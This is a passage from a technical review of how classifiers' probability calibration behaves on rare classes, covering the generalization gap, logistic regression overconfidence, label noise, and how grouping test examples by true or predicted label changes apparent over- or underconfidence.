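These differences are large for events that happen 1% or 3% of the time, but they are between two methods and don't show how far ordinary logistic regression is from the truth. The corrected method moves probabilities towards 0.5 to allow for uncertainty about the model's weights. In one of the simulations, this made its typical error smaller but left it more biased than ordinary logistic regression over much of the range. Ordinary logistic regression's average probability on the data it was fitted to also always equals the event's actual frequency, so if it gives some of those cases too low a probability, it has to give others too high a one.

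Much of this may not carry over to modern networks. King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with many parameters, including neural networks, but Xenopoulos and colleagues found the opposite effect in a small neural network, which gave rare classes probabilities that were too high. Unlike a logistic regression with a few inputs, a neural network can memorise its rare cases one by one.

### Probabilities for cases that belong to the rare class

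Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that machine learning classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimate the probability that rare-class cases belong to that class, even when overall calibration looks good. To correct this, they drew many balanced samples from the data, calibrated a model on each, and averaged the results. This greatly improved the probabilities for rare cases and had little effect on overall calibration.

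They proposed the stratified Brier score to detect the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that the stratified version is computed separately for cases with and without the event. This groups cases by true label, which has the same weakness here as it did for ECE in the intensive-care study. For example, a disease might affect 5% of patients, and two models might be unable to tell who has it.

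| Probability given to every patient | Brier score, patients with the disease | Brier score, patients without it | Brier score, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Lower scores are better. The first model is perfectly calibrated but scores very poorly on patients with the disease. The second overstates the risk tenfold but scores much better on these patients. A poor score on the rare class can therefore mean either that the model underestimates that class's probability or that it can't recognise the class.

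Lechuga López and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in their intensive-care models. The Brier score was much worse for patients who had a condition than for those who didn't. Giving the patients with the condition more weight in training narrowed the difference, but it made the score worse for the other patients and overall.

For patients who have a condition, the right answer is 1, so a model can only err by giving a probability that is too low. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means its probability for "absent" is too high. The patients cited earlier as evidence of overconfidence on rare conditions could therefore equally be evidence that models underestimate those conditions and overestimate the common answer.

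### Lower trust in rare-class examples

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, encountered the bias towards common classes when detecting wrong labels in training data. Large training sets often contain such labels, and one way to find them is to train a model and give each example a trust score, based for instance on the probability the model assigns to the example's recorded label. Users then remove or recheck the examples with the lowest scores.

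If the model leans towards the common class, correctly labelled rare examples will look mislabelled. In a collection of text messages that was about 90% legitimate and the rest spam, the five messages with the lowest trust scores were all labelled "spam", three of them correctly. After calibration, the five lowest-scoring messages included two spam messages wrongly labelled "legitimate".

Chibane and colleagues found the same tendency in linear classifiers across 19 datasets of text and tables. When they removed the least trusted examples first, those from rare classes disappeared faster than the rest. After calibration, they disappeared at about the same rate. The researchers calibrated with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the model's scores, and isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps. Unlike temperature scaling, both can raise one class's probability while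 lowering another's.

Chibane and colleagues describe the models as underconfident on rare classes and overconfident on common ones. But they group examples by recorded label and measure trust rather than the difference between confidence and accuracy. A rare example may get a low trust score simply because it is hard to classify. Even well-calibrated models usually give a lower probability to the recorded label of a rare example, so it is surprising that calibration evened out the scores so completely.

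Wrong labels may be part of the explanation. The training labels came from simple rules, and between 3% and 50% were wrong, depending on the dataset, while the data used for calibration had correct labels. Calibration could therefore have offset some of the harm from the wrong labels as well as any effect of class size. When Chibane and colleagues calibrated on data with the same kind of wrong labels, the classifiers they trained on the filtered data were on the whole no better than those trained without calibration.

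## The view that overconfidence follows training-set size and the generalization gap

A network trained on 500 dogs and five otters may be overconfident about otters simply because five photographs are too few to learn from. If so, training it on only five dogs as well would probably leave it just as overconfident about otters. On this view, overconfidence depends on the generalization gap, which is the test error minus the training error. A network that gets 2% of its training images wrong and 30% of new ones has a gap of 28 percentage points, and some of its confidence must rest on details that don't recur in new images. Class size matters only because networks usually generalize worse from fewer examples.

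### Shrinking every class of CIFAR-100

One way to test this view is to shrink all the classes together. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, and on random samples of 60%, 10% and 5%, which have about 300, 50 and 25 per class. Every class was about equally common in training and in testing, so class frequencies did not bias the networks towards particular classes.

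Overconfidence still grew with each cut in training data, mostly because accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. The networks trained on less data also received fewer weight updates, because each pass through the data was shorter, but that should have made them less confident, if anything.

The result shows that a network can become more overconfident without any imbalance, but imbalance may still add to the effect. To find out, one would compare how overconfident the network is on a class with 50 images when every class has 50 and when half of the classes have 500. Zhao and colleagues ran both experiments, but they note only that small classes lead to overconfidence in each.

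### A proof with three kinds of photograph

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a smaller dataset can make a classifier more overconfident. They construct a problem with only three possible inputs, which we can picture as three kinds of photograph. Half of the photographs show dogs on land, almost half show otters in water, and a tiny share show otters on land. An otter on land looks somewhat like a dog on land, but a classifier can tell them apart, so perfect accuracy is possible.

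They then compare two linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs as logistic regression does. One is trained on $n$ photographs and the other on $30n$. One photograph in $20n$ shows an otter on land. If $n$ is 100, that is one in 2,000, so a dataset of 100 photographs has a 95% chance of containing none.

Without any otters on land in its training set, the first classifier learns to label every photograph taken on land as a dog. It can keep lowering its training loss by increasing its weights, up to a limit that Zhao and colleagues set. If the limit is high enough, the classifier is almost certain about every photograph, including an otter on land, which it labels a dog. The second classifier also becomes almost certain, but if its dataset contains even one otter on land, it has to classify that photograph correctly to reach a low loss, and it ends up classifying all three kinds of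 photograph correctly.

The theorem states that the result holds with a probability of at least 90% when the second classifier has 30 times as much data, but the proof uses 50 times as much. A dataset of 5,000 photographs has a 92% chance of including an otter on land, while one of 3,000 has a 78% chance. Correcting this error changes the constant but doesn't affect the argument.

The bigger limitation is that the proven effect is tiny. The first classifier misclassifies about one photograph in 2,000, so its confidence gap is about 0.05 percentage points. The CIFAR-100 experiment is much better evidence that the effect is large enough to matter.

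The proof helps separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of class imbalance, because dogs and otters each make up half of the data. The classifier is overconfident because its training data lacks a rare kind of otter. A set of only five otter photographs will lack many kinds, whether there are five photographs of dogs or 500.

### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, make the general case for this view. They measure ECE on the training data as well as the test data, and start from an inequality:

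$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

This is true of any two numbers that aren't negative. The last term is what they call the calibration generalization gap. The substance lies in two claims about networks trained by minimizing NLL:

- The training ECE is close to zero, even early in training, when the network still gets many training images wrong.
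- The calibration generalization gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap in error.

If both are true, the test ECE can't be much larger than the generalization gap. A network with a training error of 2% and a test error of 12% would have a test ECE of at most about 10 percentage points.

Carrell and colleagues tested the claims mainly on pictures of cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a collection of several million images produced by a generative model. In one experiment, they trained a vision transformer on 10,000 images, with 100 passes through the data. For the first 1,000 or so updates, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20% for part of that time. After that, it began to fit the training images much better than the test images. It made most of its predictions with confidence above 0.9, and its test ECE rose while its test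 error kept falling. By the end, the training error and training ECE were close to zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error.

One would expect that end point for a network that interpolates its training data, meaning that it classifies every training example correctly. As training continues, its confidence keeps rising towards 1, where its ECE would equal its test error. Real training runs end before that, so the ECE usually stays somewhat below the test error.

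Carrell and colleagues trained eight networks on training sets of between 500 and 10,000 images. The networks' ECE rose almost linearly with their final test error. For comparison, they trained another network on new images in every pass, so it could not memorize them. Its test ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

This comparison is the most informative part of the paper because it separates the effect of inaccuracy from the effect of memorization. If two networks make the same number of mistakes on new images but one fits its training images much better, only that one will be badly overconfident. Guo and colleagues' LeNet, which was inaccurate but fairly well calibrated, was probably too small to memorize CIFAR-100.

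The claims also held for several other kinds of network, including ResNets and MLP-Mixers, and in a version with ten classes. Carrell and colleagues say the claims aren't universal and that they don't know exactly where the claims fail. They trained the networks without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping), so memorizing was easier than it often is in practice.

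More recent models also lose calibration late in training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, studied eight models on image classification and multiple-choice questions and found that early versions were better calibrated than later ones. Further training or fine-tuning improved accuracy only slightly but greatly increased calibration error. They propose using the early version as a reference when calibrating the final one.

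If overconfidence depends on the generalization gap, a method that learns more from the same images should also improve calibration. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained networks on subsets of 2,000 and 5,000 images with a modified loss. This loss compares the probability the network gives the true class on one image with the probabilities it gives that class on other images in the batch. The networks were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained on the same images with the usual loss. That fits the view, although the modified loss might also affect confidence directly.

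None of these experiments measures calibration class by class. The claims can explain overconfidence on rare classes only if they hold within each class, and a network can be well calibrated on its training data as a whole but not on each class. Zhao and colleagues' half-undersampled experiment is at least compatible with the idea. The error rate was 3.8 times as high for the small classes as for the large ones, and the confidence gap was 4.9 times as high, so most of the difference between the gaps could come from worse generalization.

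### Overconfidence in logistic regression

Memorization can't be the only cause of overconfidence, because Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far too much data to memorize. In their setting, the true probabilities follow a logistic regression, so the model has the right form and only needs to estimate its weights.

Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $d$ the number of inputs, each of which has one weight. When the model gives an outcome a probability $p$ above 0.5, the overconfidence is approximately

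$$p - P(\text{outcome occurs} \mid \text{model gives } p) \approx C_p \cdot \frac{d}{n}$$

The constant $C_p$ is positive and depends on $p$ and on how strongly the inputs predict the outcome. Bai and colleagues simulated a model with 2,000 examples and 100 inputs, which makes $d/n$ 0.05, and it was overconfident at every level of confidence. Doubling the number of examples would roughly halve the overconfidence, and doubling the number of inputs would roughly double it.

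The cause is noise in the estimated weights. Suppose one of the 100 inputs has no effect on the outcome. Among 2,000 examples, it will still be slightly correlated with the outcome by chance, so the model gives it a small weight. The other weights contain similar errors. When the model scores a new case, these errors raise or lower the score at random, and the cases with the highest scores tend to be those whose scores were raised. On average, their true probabilities are lower than the model predicts.

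Bai and colleagues work this out exactly. Think of the true weights as an arrow of length $\|w_\star\|$ and the estimated weights as an arrow of length $\|\hat{w}\|$, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Among the cases to which the model gives probability $p$, the outcome occurs with probability

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

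Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit into a probability, $\sigma^{-1}$ is its inverse, and $Z$ is a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose the true arrow has length 2, and the estimated arrow has length 2.2 and points 20 degrees away from it. When the model gives a probability of 0.90, its logit is 2.20, but the average true logit of such cases is only 1.88 because the estimated arrow is too long and points slightly in the wrong direction. That alone lowers the probability to 0.87.

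The true logits also vary from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.68, which lowers the average probability further because the logistic curve flattens towards 1. For example, logits of 2.88 and 0.88 correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.71, which average 0.83, less than the 0.87 at their midpoint of 1.88. With the actual spread, the outcome occurs in about 85% of the cases to which the model gives 90%.

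Overconfidence becomes extreme when a model has fewer training examples than inputs. The model can then separate the two outcomes perfectly in the training data, so its weights grow without limit and push nearly all its probabilities to 0 or 1. Interpolating networks behave similarly.

Bai and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, no penalty on large weights, and a large number of input variables. If the number of variables were small and fixed while the number of examples grew, chance errors would make the model overconfident about as often as underconfident. Adding a penalty on large weights generally reduces the overconfidence. They also construct a different function for turning scores into probabilities that makes a model underconfident at some confidence levels, so chance errors don't always lead to overconfidence.

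The theorem doesn't cover imbalanced classes, because its inputs are centred on zero and its model has no intercept, which makes both outcomes equally common. Here $n$ is the number of all examples, and the proof doesn't justify replacing it with the number of examples of a rare class. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a rare class must be more overconfident, even though Allison argued that the number of rare cases is what matters in logistic regression.

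### Pretraining and long fine-tuning

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained only on a single dataset. Today, developers usually pretrain a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one for a specific task. A network that can already recognize fur, water and whiskers needs to learn less from five photographs of otters. If it generalizes better as a result, it should also be less overconfident.

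*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) provides indirect evidence that pretraining weakens the effect of dataset size. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A vision transformer that started from DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabelled images, was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch. The underconfident image models that Hekler and colleagues studied also had massive pretraining, but they differed from older models in design and training methods too. Neither comparison varies the amount of fine-tuning data, so neither tests the effect directly.

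Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, varied the training-set size from 143 to 2,818 examples. They fine-tuned Laya, a model built on a pretrained text network, to answer questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. With four passes through the data, expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.7% for the smallest set and 7.0% for the largest, with no clear trend in between.

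Those four passes involved far fewer weight updates on the smaller sets than on the full set, so Khan and Misri also trained on two of the smaller sets for as many updates as they had used on the full set.

| Training examples | Updates | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 12 | 6.7% |
| 143 | 160 | 20.6% |
| 564 | 32 | 5.3% |
| 564 | 160 | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 160 | 7.0% |

With equal numbers of updates, ECE is about three times as high for the smallest set as for the largest. For 143 examples, 160 updates mean roughly 50 passes through the data. The long training reduced the test error only from 25.7% to 23.8%, a change that may be due to chance, while the ECE rose almost to the level of the error, as Carrell and colleagues would expect of a network that has memorized its training data. In this case, brief fine-tuning seems to have prevented the overconfidence that usually comes with a small dataset.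 Pretraining made that possible, since a network trained from scratch for 12 updates would have learned very little.

Each long run on a small set was done only once, though, and the ECE figures are for a network with calibration corrections. Laya's training program uses a loss designed to improve calibration, then fits temperatures on a tenth of the training examples. With 143 examples, it fits them on only 14, so some of the calibration error may come from poorly fitted temperatures. Khan and Misri also didn't train a network without pretraining for comparison.

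### Noisy labels and underconfidence

Wrong labels can have the opposite effect. In the random-label experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the network was underconfident on the affected classes. They explain this with a simple case in which all photographs of dogs look alike and 30% of them have the wrong label in training. With enough data, a classifier would learn to give "dog" a probability of 0.70. If the test labels were correct, it would be right every time, so its confidence gap would be −0.30.

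The classifier in this example can't memorize which photographs have wrong labels, because the photographs all look alike. A large network eventually can, so Zhao and colleagues attribute its underconfidence to when training stopped. When they added label noise to all the classes, validation accuracy peaked after 61 passes, compared with 172 for clean data. After those 61 passes, the network hadn't yet fitted all the wrong labels.

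Khan and Misri also found underconfidence after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. Laya was overconfident when trained on clean labels, but its mean confidence was below its accuracy in every run with noisy labels, including those with 10%, 20% and 40% of labels wrong. Part of this underconfidence may come from fitting the temperatures on examples with just as many wrong labels, because temperature scaling lowers confidence when a wrong label makes a correct prediction look wrong.

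Label noise matters for rare classes because a class can be both small and badly labelled. A network that memorizes the training examples of such a class will be overconfident about it, while one whose training stops earlier may be underconfident, so class size alone doesn't determine which occurs.

### An underconfident network trained on 650 images

Networks trained on few, correctly labeled examples can also be underconfident. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, trained three pretrained networks to grade cervical cell samples. The dataset has 962 images in four classes, ranging from 612 images of normal samples to 74 of squamous cell carcinoma. In each round, they set images aside for calibration and testing and trained on about 650, of which about 50 showed carcinoma. About 50 is also the size of the small classes in Zhao and colleagues'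 half-undersampled experiment.

Even so, the best network classified 99.7% of test images correctly and was underconfident, with an ECE of 7.3%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.4%. The fitted temperatures averaged 0.250 for two of the networks and 0.401 for the third. A temperature of 0.25, which multiplies all the logits by four, was the lowest the search allowed, so the best temperature may have been lower still.

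Small datasets don't always make networks overconfident. The generalization gap is a better predictor here, since a network that is right 99.7% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 0.3 percentage points on average. But it doesn't explain the underconfidence. If the training error was near zero, the generalization gap was about 0.3 points, and by Carrell and colleagues' two claims, the test ECE should have been about that small. The ECE of 7.3% means that at least one of the claims fails in this case. Most likely, the network was underconfident on its training images as well.

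Albzour and Lam suggest that the underconfidence comes from showing the networks images from rare classes more often to counter the imbalance. They didn't train without this method for comparison, and it probably can't explain the whole effect. It raises the odds of the rarest class against the most common one by a factor of 8.3. A well-calibrated network that is right 99.7% of the time has an average doubt of 0.3%, and multiplying the odds by 8.3 could raise that to at most about 2.6%. The best network's average doubt was more than 7%. Perhaps fine-tuning ended before the network had become as confident as it was accurate.

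## How the answer depends on which test examples are counted

The same network can appear overconfident on its rare classes or on its common classes, depending on whether the test examples are grouped by true or predicted label and on how many examples of each class the test set contains. Much of the disagreement between published studies comes from these two choices.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has learned to tell dogs, which are common in its training data, from otters, which are rare. We test it on 100 photographs of each and get the following results. All the numbers are invented.

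| Photographs | Network's label | Number | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Dog | 95 | 0.93 |
| Dogs | Otter | 5 | 0.60 |
| Otters | Otter | 40 | 0.75 |
| Otters | Dog | 60 | 0.70 |

For the 100 photographs of otters, the confidences add up to 40 × 0.75 + 60 × 0.70 = 72, and 40 labels are correct, so the confidence gap is (72 − 40) / 100 = +0.32. For the 45 photographs that the network labels "otter", the confidences add up to 40 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.60 = 33, and 40 labels are correct, so the gap is (33 − 40) / 45 = −0.16.

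The table below also covers a test set of 1,000 dogs and 100 otters, assuming the network makes the same mistakes at the same rates and with the same confidence.

| Test set | Group | Photographs | Sum of confidences | Correct labels | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs, 100 otters | Real dogs | 100 | 91.35 | 95 | −0.04 |
| 100 dogs, 100 otters | Real otters | 100 | 72 | 40 | +0.32 |
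| 100 dogs, 100 otters | Labelled "dog" | 155 | 130.35 | 95 | +0.23 |
| 100 dogs, 100 otters | Labelled "otter" | 45 | 33 | 40 | −0.16 |
| 1,000 dogs, 100 otters | Real dogs | 1,000 | 913.5 | 950 | −0.04 |
| 1,000 dogs, 100 otters | Real otters | 100 | 72 | 40 | +0.32 |
| 1,000 dogs, 100 otters | Labelled "dog" | 1,010 | 925.5 | 950 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 dogs, 100 otters | Labelled "otter" | 90 | 60 | 40 | +0.22 |

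On the balanced test set, the otters are the overconfident class when examples are grouped by true label, but the dogs are when examples are grouped by predicted label. The difference comes mostly from 60 otters that the network labels "dog". Their confidences add up to 42 and none of the labels is correct, so they contribute an excess of 42. Grouping by true label assigns this excess to the otters, while grouping by predicted label assigns it to the dogs. The total excess over the whole test set is 28.35 either way.

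With ten times as many dogs, the gaps by true label stay the same, but both gaps by predicted label change sign. The network now labels 50 dogs and only 40 otters "otter", so most of its "otter" labels are wrong. Its "dog" labels are mostly right, because they cover 950 dogs and only 60 otters.

The network is overconfident in its "otter" labels when there are more than 3.3 dogs for every otter, and in its "dog" labels when there are fewer than 6.3. At five dogs per otter, it is overconfident in both, by 0.08 for "otter" and 0.02 for "dog".

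### Three kinds of calibration for a class

The network appears well calibrated in the pooled results for the larger test set. Its mean confidence is 0.896 and its accuracy is 0.900, although fewer than half of its "otter" labels are correct.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, criticise the usual definition of calibration because it lets overconfidence on one class cancel out underconfidence on another. In their example, a network gives half of its patients diagnosis A and the other half diagnosis B, always with confidence 0.6. Diagnosis A is right 20% of the time, and diagnosis B is always right. Overall, 60% of the diagnoses are right, so the network is calibrated by the usual definition, even though 0.6 is far too high for diagnosis A and far too low for diagnosis B.

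Something similar happened with a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Its predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 were right about as often as their confidence implied. Within that range, however, accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. CIFAR-10 is balanced, so this can happen without rare classes.

There are at least three ways to define calibration for a single class. As before, $Y$ is the true class, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, and $p_k(X)$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$. Each condition must hold for every class $k$ and every probability $p$ that occurs.

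| Calibration | Condition | Example of what it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label | $P(Y=k \mid \hat{Y}=k, \hat{P}=p) = p$ | Of the patients whom the network diagnoses with disease $k$ at confidence 0.6, 60% have it. |
| Class-wise | $P(Y=k \mid p_k(X)=p) = p$ | Of the patients to whom the network gives a 5% probability of disease $k$, whatever its diagnosis, 5% have it. |
| True-label | $P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=k, \hat{P}=p) = p$ | Of the patients who have disease $k$ and receive some diagnosis at confidence 0.6, 60% receive the right one. |

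Top-label calibration is most useful to a patient who has just received a diagnosis. Class-wise calibration helps a doctor decide whether to test for a rare disease to which the network assigns a small probability. Neither the patient nor the doctor can use true-label calibration, because they would have to know the disease already, but it can be useful to someone who reviews old cases after the true diagnoses are known.

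With two classes, top-label and class-wise calibration are equivalent. With more classes, they agree for probabilities above 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability is always the predicted one, but they can differ at lower probabilities.

Class-wise calibration also covers the probabilities of classes that the network doesn't predict, and it can get worse while the calibration of the network's confidence in its predicted class improves. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022), in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*, tested a correction that adjusts only this confidence and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other classes. For a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) trained on imbalanced artificial data, using the correction with a calibration method called histogram binning lowered ECE by 42% compared with ordinary histogram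 binning but raised the class-wise error by 32%.

Only true-label calibration is unaffected by test prevalence. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain the difference with two ways of splitting up the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes, which they take from earlier work by Murphy and Winkler. For a classifier, the outcome is the true label:

$$P(\text{prediction}, \text{label}) = P(\text{prediction})\,P(\text{label} \mid \text{prediction}) = P(\text{label})\,P(\text{prediction} \mid \text{label})$$

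$P(\text{label} \mid \text{prediction})$ describes calibration in the usual sense. It changes if dogs become more common, even if the network's prediction for each dog stays the same. $P(\text{prediction} \mid \text{label})$ doesn't change, but it mainly describes how well the network tells the classes apart. Lerch and colleagues warn that there is no general theory of what $P(\text{prediction} \mid \text{label})$ should look like for a good forecast.

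### How a calibrated network can look overconfident on a rare class

A network that can't tell the classes apart can still be perfectly calibrated. If 90% of the photographs show dogs and 10% show otters, and all are too blurred to tell apart, the best the network can do is answer "dog" every time with confidence 0.9. Its accuracy is then zero on the otters, a gap of +0.90, and 100% on the dogs, a gap of −0.10.

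Xenopoulos and colleagues trained a network that behaved this way. One of the ten classes made up half of the data, and the only input was a feature unrelated to the class. The network correctly gave the largest class a probability of about 0.5 every time. For the nine smaller classes, the true-label gap would be about +0.5.

The same thing happens when the photographs do contain information. Suppose a network labels 900 photographs "dog" and 100 "otter", all with confidence 0.8, and 80% of the labels in each group are correct.

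| Group | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | 720 | 180 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Labelled "otter" | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Real dogs | 720 | 20 | 0.97 | −0.17 |
| Real otters | 80 | 180 | 0.31 | +0.49 |

With two classes, a network can be calibrated both when test examples are grouped by true label and when they are grouped by predicted label only if it predicts the two classes equally often at each confidence level below 1. This rarely happens on imbalanced test data. A positive gap among examples that truly belong to a rare class is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the network's probabilities.

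Weighting the true-label gaps by class size shows whether some of the overconfidence is real, because in a calibrated network the weighted gaps add up to zero. For the blurred photographs, 10% of +0.90 and 90% of −0.10 cancel out. In the half-undersampled CIFAR-100 experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the gaps were positive for both the undersampled classes and the full ones, so they can't cancel. The network was overconfident on that test set, and the way the images are sorted affects only how the excess confidence is divided between the two groups.

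### The same trap in forecasting

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes this problem in supermarkets' sales forecasts for individual items. Many people evaluate such forecasts by checking whether they were high enough for the best-selling items. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts are usually too low for these items, because the day's best-sellers include many that happened to sell more than expected. Conversely, the forecast was too high for every item that sold nothing, since expected sales are never below zero. Tichy recommends grouping items by their forecasts and comparing the average forecast in each group with average sales.

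Lerch and colleagues use a simulation to show how much sorting by outcome can mislead. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with the noise accounting for two-thirds of the variance. Two forecasters know the predictable part. One reports it, while the other, called the extremist, always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all outcomes | Mean absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
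|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Adds 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

When forecasters are judged only on extreme outcomes, the one who makes extreme predictions seems better. Judging them this way still ranks them correctly when there is little noise. Similarly, sorting test examples by true label should mislead least when a rare class is easy to recognise.

How well calibrated a classifier seems for a rare class can depend on whether test examples are grouped by true class or by predicted probability. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) compared methods for imbalanced data on 36 datasets. When examples were grouped by predicted probability, the methods that rebalanced the training data generally overestimated the probability of the rare class, while a method that didn't rebalance was well calibrated on 21 of the datasets. But the rebalancing methods had better Brier scores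 when only rare-class examples were counted, which made them seem better calibrated for that class.

Some researchers still use scores of this kind to judge calibration. *Probabilistic patient risk profiling with pair-copula constructions* (2025) computes the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score separately for each true class, to check whether a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated for rare and common classes. Like the stratified Brier score, these scores can favour a classifier that overstates the probability of the rare class.

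### Reasons to report the true-label gap anyway

Knowing that a network is calibrated over all patients is of little use to a patient with a rare disease. The true-label gap measures how overconfident the network is on patients who have that disease, whatever the cause. In the example of the blurred photographs, adjusting the probabilities wouldn't help, but a sharper camera might. People would not know they needed one unless someone reported the results for the real otters.

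Pooled scores can hide such a failure, as with the model that detects no birds. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) gives a similar example. If one X-ray in 100 shows a disease, a model that always gives the disease zero probability has a Brier score of 0.01. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) also warns that the Brier score can favour naive systems when classes are imbalanced.

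The chest X-ray paper recommends the stratified Brier score instead, and suggests that the sum of its two parts could also be a training target. The separate scores are informative, but the sum is a poor target if one wants calibrated probabilities. On the blurred photographs, always giving "otter" a probability of 0.1 yields a sum of 0.82, while always giving it 0.5 yields a lower, and therefore better, sum of 0.50. Lerch and colleagues explain that, in general, if a score's weight depends on the outcome, forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating the probabilities of outcomes that carry more weight.

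Fairness researchers have a similar reason to look at true labels. Xenopoulos and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues about scores that estimate people's risk of having a condition. One might want these scores to be calibrated within each group, the average score among people with the condition to be the same in every group, and the average score among people without it to be the same in every group. If the condition is more common in one group than in another, no score can meet all three requirements unless it predicts perfectly.

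Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of another, and nothing else is known about anyone. A calibrated score gives everybody in the first group 0.1 and everybody in the second 0.3, so people with the disease score lower in the first group. Reporting only calibration would hide this difference. Someone who reported only the average scores of people with the disease might wrongly conclude that the probabilities were incorrect.

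Some methods can even offer a guarantee for images grouped by true label. Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible classes, which should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If 90% of the images show dogs and the rest show otters, the sets could meet this target by containing the right answer for 95% of the dogs but only 45% of the otters. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* therefore reports results separately for images whose true class is common and those whose true class is rare. One of the methods it tests splits the calibration data into these two groups and calibrates each separately. Rare classes can then be included in more of the sets, but the sets become larger. This isn't possible with a single predicted label and a confidence, because the label must be either "dog" or "otter".

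### What the earlier studies counted

The table classifies the main studies by how they grouped test examples and by the share of each class in their test data. For Islam and colleagues and *Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, the entries refer to the plots presented as evidence about individual classes.

| Study | Grouping | Class shares in the test data | Overconfident class |
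|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, confidence gaps | True label | Balanced | Rare |
| Zhao and colleagues, ECE of single classes | Predicted label | Balanced | Direction not stated |
| Lechuga López and colleagues | True label | Imbalanced | Rare |
| Wallace and Dahabreh | True label | Imbalanced | Common |
| Xenopoulos and colleagues | Probability of each class | Same as in training | Rare |
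| Schwinger and colleagues | Probability of each species | Different from training | Rare, in two of four models |
| McDowell and colleagues | Probability of each class | Balanced | Common |
| Chen and Su | All classes pooled | Balanced | Common, but no results by class |
| Islam and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Common |
| *Dual-Branch Temperature Scaling* | Not stated | Not stated | Common |

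Lechuga López and colleagues group test examples the same way as Wallace and Dahabreh but reach the opposite conclusion, only because the same error can be described in two ways. When a model is too confident that a rare case belongs to the common class, it can be called overconfident on rare cases or overconfident in the common class.

The results of Zhao et al. and McDowell et al. needn't conflict either. On a balanced test set, the otter network reproduces both, with a gap of +0.32 for the real otters and +0.23 for the photographs labelled "dog".

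Zhao and colleagues' network may have behaved similarly. In a version of the experiment that kept only 5% of the training images for the small classes, they computed the ECE by predicted label for ten classes. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE for the large classes but raised it for the small ones. Since the network was overconfident overall, temperature scaling presumably lowered its confidence. If that worsened calibration for the small classes, predictions of those classes can't have been very overconfident to begin with, and they may have been underconfident, like the "otter" labels. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether these errors reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, so this is a guess.

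The choice of which test examples to count matters for their advice, though. They propose fitting a separate temperature for each predicted class, because the true label is unknown when the network is in use. They found that the network is far too confident about images from small classes, but this doesn't imply that it needs a high temperature when it predicts a small class. On the balanced test set, the otter network would need to be less confident in its "dog" labels and more confident in its "otter" labels.

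McDowell and colleagues call a two-class model overconfident if its probabilities are too far from 0.5 in both directions, and biased towards a class if its probabilities are consistently too high for that class. A biased model is too confident when it predicts that class and not confident enough when it predicts the other. Changing the class shares between training and testing produces bias. Memorizing the training data makes a model overconfident in both classes, though perhaps not equally. The otter network shows both problems on the balanced test set, since its gaps by predicted label have opposite signs but don't cancel.

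Something must have gone wrong in training to make Xenopoulos and colleagues' network give the rare classes too much probability, because neither the grouping nor the test prevalence can explain it.

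## Does scarcity raise confidence or only lower accuracy?

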